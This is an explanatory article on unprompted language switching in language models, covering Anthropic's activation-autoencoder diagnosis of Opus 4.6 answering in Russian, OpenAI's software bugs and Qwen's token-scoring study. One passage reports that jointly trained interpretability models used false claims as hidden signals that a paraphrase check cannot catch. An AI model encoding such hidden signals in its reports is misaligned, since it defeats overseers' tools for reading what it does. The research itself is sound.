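The sample prompt begins "Mom is sleeping in the next room". Its writer is drinking vodka at 3 a.m., can't sleep and feels like dying. An early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian.

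Anthropic's researchers found signs of Russian in the model's internal activity before the word "vodka", which looks like the obvious reason for the switch. They used a tool that describes this activity in English. At the word "next", its output was "the text opens with Russian", and at "sitting" it described the message as "broken English, likely translated from Russian." The model reads from left to right, so its activity at "next" can't depend on "vodka", which comes later.

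The researchers got the same result when they tracked the model's features. A feature for Russia, which makes words like "Moscow" more likely, also became active at "next".

Anthropic hasn't said what in the first six words suggested Russian. "Mom" without "my" is one possible cue, since Russian often leaves out the possessive, but many English speakers leave it out too. The prompt may also have been translated from Russian, in which case the model identified its origin correctly and its only mistake was the language it answered in.

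### Turning activations into text

The tool is a natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic called an activation oracle in February. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explained the method in May in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

At every token, each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation. The model uses these numbers to choose its next tokens, but a person can't read them. The autoencoder uses two more copies of the model to put them into words. The first, the verbalizer, takes a fixed prompt with an activation in place of one word and writes a description of that activation. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

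Training makes the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, by minimizing

loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, *z* is the description, *R*(*z*) is the activation rebuilt from it, and ‖…‖² is the squared distance between the two. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and gets more reward for descriptions that lead to a closer match. The reconstructor learns at the same time, by moving its output towards the original activation.

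The verbalizer gets no correct descriptions to learn from during this stage, because nobody knows what they would be. An untrained copy of the model produced nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers began with supervised fine-tuning on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage.

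They scored each autoencoder by comparing its loss with the error from always guessing the average activation. If that guess has an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder has a loss of 0.20, the score is 1 − 0.20/0.50, or 0.6. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

### How a description can be wrong

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. "The text opens with Russian" is false, because the message opens in English, but it could still help the reconstructor, which may have learned to associate such phrases with activations involving Russian. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this objection to the whole method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, arguing that a sentence can identify an activation and still explain it wrongly.

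An autoencoder can score well on reconstruction even when most of its claims are implausible. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment with a small Qwen model in which an autoencoder was initially fine-tuned on deliberately false descriptions. Its final reconstruction score was 0.68, almost as good as the 0.70 of a normally trained one, although 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. Only 7.6 percent of the normally trained version's claims were judged plausible. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did much better. Its claims about the theme of a text held up 64 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for claims that named a person or thing and 24 percent for claims that gave a detail.

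The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the pair wasn't relying on exact wording. But this test can't detect a pair that uses false claims as signals, because a paraphrase preserves the false claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that pairs trained together consistently used false claims this way in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth.

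Another risk is that the verbalizer, which is itself a language model, may add its own inferences. Anthropic made the verbalizer it used in February from an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. If that snapshot had already learned to treat some English as translated Russian, the verbalizer could have reported Russian in activations that contained little sign of it.

The Russian finding is nevertheless more reliable than a typical claim from such a tool. It concerns a theme, and it recurred at many tokens, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found to be a sign that a claim is true. The feature for Russia also supports the finding, and that evidence doesn't rely on a language model's description.

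There is also evidence that a model's activations can contain signs of a writer's native language that the model doesn't report when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used English essays by writers with nine different native languages. They asked a small Qwen model to name each writer's native language, either from the essay or from descriptions of the model's own activations while it read the essay. The model was generally more accurate with the descriptions.

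### From the activations to the training data

To test whether vodka mattered, the researchers replaced it with champagne. The model still replied in Russian.

They then ran the tool on five conversations in which the model had switched languages, one each into Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and searched the descriptions for names of languages. The language of the eventual reply appeared well before the model wrote anything in it, while other foreign languages were almost never mentioned. The tool therefore wasn't naming languages at random. But Anthropic published no comparison with similar messages that the model answered in English, so it isn't known how often the model took a user for a Russian speaker and replied in English anyway.

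These results led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some supervised fine-tuning examples into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found training data that matched this description.

Such data would train a model to use signs of translation as a cue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 examples have English prompts. In 100 of them, the prompt is translated from Russian but the response is still in Russian. Another 100 prompts sound just as Russian but have English responses. A model that didn't use the wording would give every prompt a 1 in 1,000 chance of a Russian response. A model that used it could give the 200 Russian-sounding prompts a 1 in 2 chance and the rest zero. The second model predicts the training data much better, so fine-tuning favours it. It would rarely switch languages overall but would often switch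 on Russian-sounding messages, even after someone replaced an obvious Russian reference.

Anthropic hasn't published what it did about the fault, including whether it removed the faulty examples, retrained the model or checked that the switching had stopped. It reported the switching only for earlier versions of Opus 4.6, which suggests that the released model switched less or not at all. For the next fault in the system card, in which the model invented instructions from a fictional company, Anthropic did say that it had applied no specific fix and that the final model made the mistake much less often.

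### How strong is the diagnosis?

Anthropic wrote in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, that the tool had helped it find "training data that caused this." Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the data "corroborated" their hypothesis.

The diagnosis is convincing mainly because the researchers predicted an unusual fault and then found it. Their case would be stronger if they had reported how many faulty examples there were, whether these covered all five languages, and whether a model trained without them still switched. Large training sets contain many kinds of errors, so a determined search might find some mismatched examples even if they didn't cause the switching. Still, the faulty examples are a very likely cause, and this is the best published evidence that such examples can make a model switch languages without being asked.

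o1 may not have had the same fault. Opus 4.6 changed the language of its answer, apparently because it took the user for a speaker of that language. According to press reports, o1 changed language in its displayed reasoning and then answered in English. Examples with English prompts and Russian responses would teach a model to answer in Russian. A similar mistake would produce o1's pattern only if a developer translated the prompts and answers but left the reasoning in the original language. That is possible, but there is no evidence that it happened.

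The case doesn't support the data-vendor explanation either. The fault was a mismatch within the examples, and Anthropic hasn't said who prepared them.

### Two software bugs at OpenAI

A language switch can also come from the software that runs a model, even if the model's training data is sound. After gpt-5-codex came out in September 2025, users complained that OpenAI's coding tool Codex had got worse, and some reported answers that changed language mid-sentence. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the Codex team's investigation. The team improved the tool's feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that ran it.

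They attributed the language switches to a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format. The bug gave the model sequences of tokens unlike those it had seen in training. It affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions, and a fix was due within days.

The example in Tibo's account is an answer about where a program uses a certain function. After several sentences in English, the last sentence, in Korean, tells the user what to change if they remove the function. The Korean makes sense and continues the English, which shows that a bug can produce a coherent switch. The forum commenter who translated o1's foreign paragraphs and found that they made sense had therefore not ruled out a bug.

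The Codex bug affected final answers. If the fix worked, the bug is also unlikely to explain the non-English words that Apollo Research found in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning three months later.

OpenAI had traced a more dramatic failure in February 2024, seven months before it released o1-preview. ChatGPT began to write nonsense, and users' screenshots showed it moving between several languages, according to Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)*. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the failure to a change that made some of the company's graphics chips compute incorrect results, so the model picked slightly wrong tokens. ChatGPT was back to normal within about eight hours after OpenAI began investigating.

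| Model | Switch | Reported cause | Reported result of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, February 2024 | Several languages within nonsense | Incorrect results on some chips | Normal output |
| gpt-5-codex, autumn 2025 | Coherent foreign text in answers | Bug in constrained sampling | None given |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Answers in the user's supposed language | Translated prompts with untranslated responses | None given |

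### What the other developers have published

Alibaba's Qwen team has studied what happens inside a model when it switches languages. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B write in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet and looked at the points where a token from the wrong language was probable enough to be chosen. That token was the most probable one at 57 percent of these points, so random sampling alone doesn't explain many of the switches. A token from the right language was almost always among the three most probable.

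The study found a partial cause in how a model scores tokens. Each token has its own list of numbers, called an embedding, and its score is

score = ‖*h*‖ × ‖*e*‖ × cos(*h*, *e*)

where *h* is the model's final activation, *e* is the token's embedding, and the cosine measures how well their directions match. Tokens from widely used languages tend to have longer embeddings, which raises their scores. Suppose a Hebrew token has a cosine of 0.30 and a length of 1.0, while a Chinese token has a cosine of 0.26 and a length of 1.2. The Hebrew token fits better, but the Chinese one wins by 0.312 to 0.30 (the length of *h* is the same for both).

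Zhang and colleagues point out that this can't explain mixing between English and Chinese, because tokens in both languages have long embeddings. They built a filter that blocks tokens from the wrong language, and it greatly reduced the switching. They didn't trace the switching to particular training data.

DeepSeek suggested that R1-Zero's language mixing might come from its pretraining data, but doesn't appear to have published a test of this. Google doesn't appear to have published a diagnosis, and the forum exchange about Gemini's Spanish summaries ended without one.

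### What a diagnosis of o1 would need

OpenAI has investigated its models' increasing mentions of goblins and gremlins much more thoroughly than anyone has investigated o1's switching. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains the cause. The company first counted the words and found them concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

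OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward for a nerdy style was higher for the outputs with the words. The model also mentioned creatures more as training went on when it wasn't using the nerdy personality, and the words turned up in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and still had the habit of mentioning creatures.

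Together, these investigations suggest the evidence that OpenAI would need for o1:

1. The raw traces behind the summaries that users posted, to establish whether o1 or the summarizer changed language.
2. A count of foreign text in a large random sample of traces, broken down by language, subject and length.
3. The probability of the first foreign token in each switched trace, recomputed on software known to work. A tiny probability would suggest a bug, and a high one would suggest training.
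4. The same counts for versions of o1 saved at each stage of training.
5. A search of the fine-tuning examples for reasoning in an unexpected language, and a comparison of the rewards for traces with and without foreign text on the same problems.
6. A version of o1 retrained without the suspected examples or reward, and a clear drop in switching as a result.

Retraining would be by far the most expensive step. The first step would take minutes if OpenAI still has the conversations. Someone would only have to open the trace behind Rishab Jain's post and check whether it contains Chinese.
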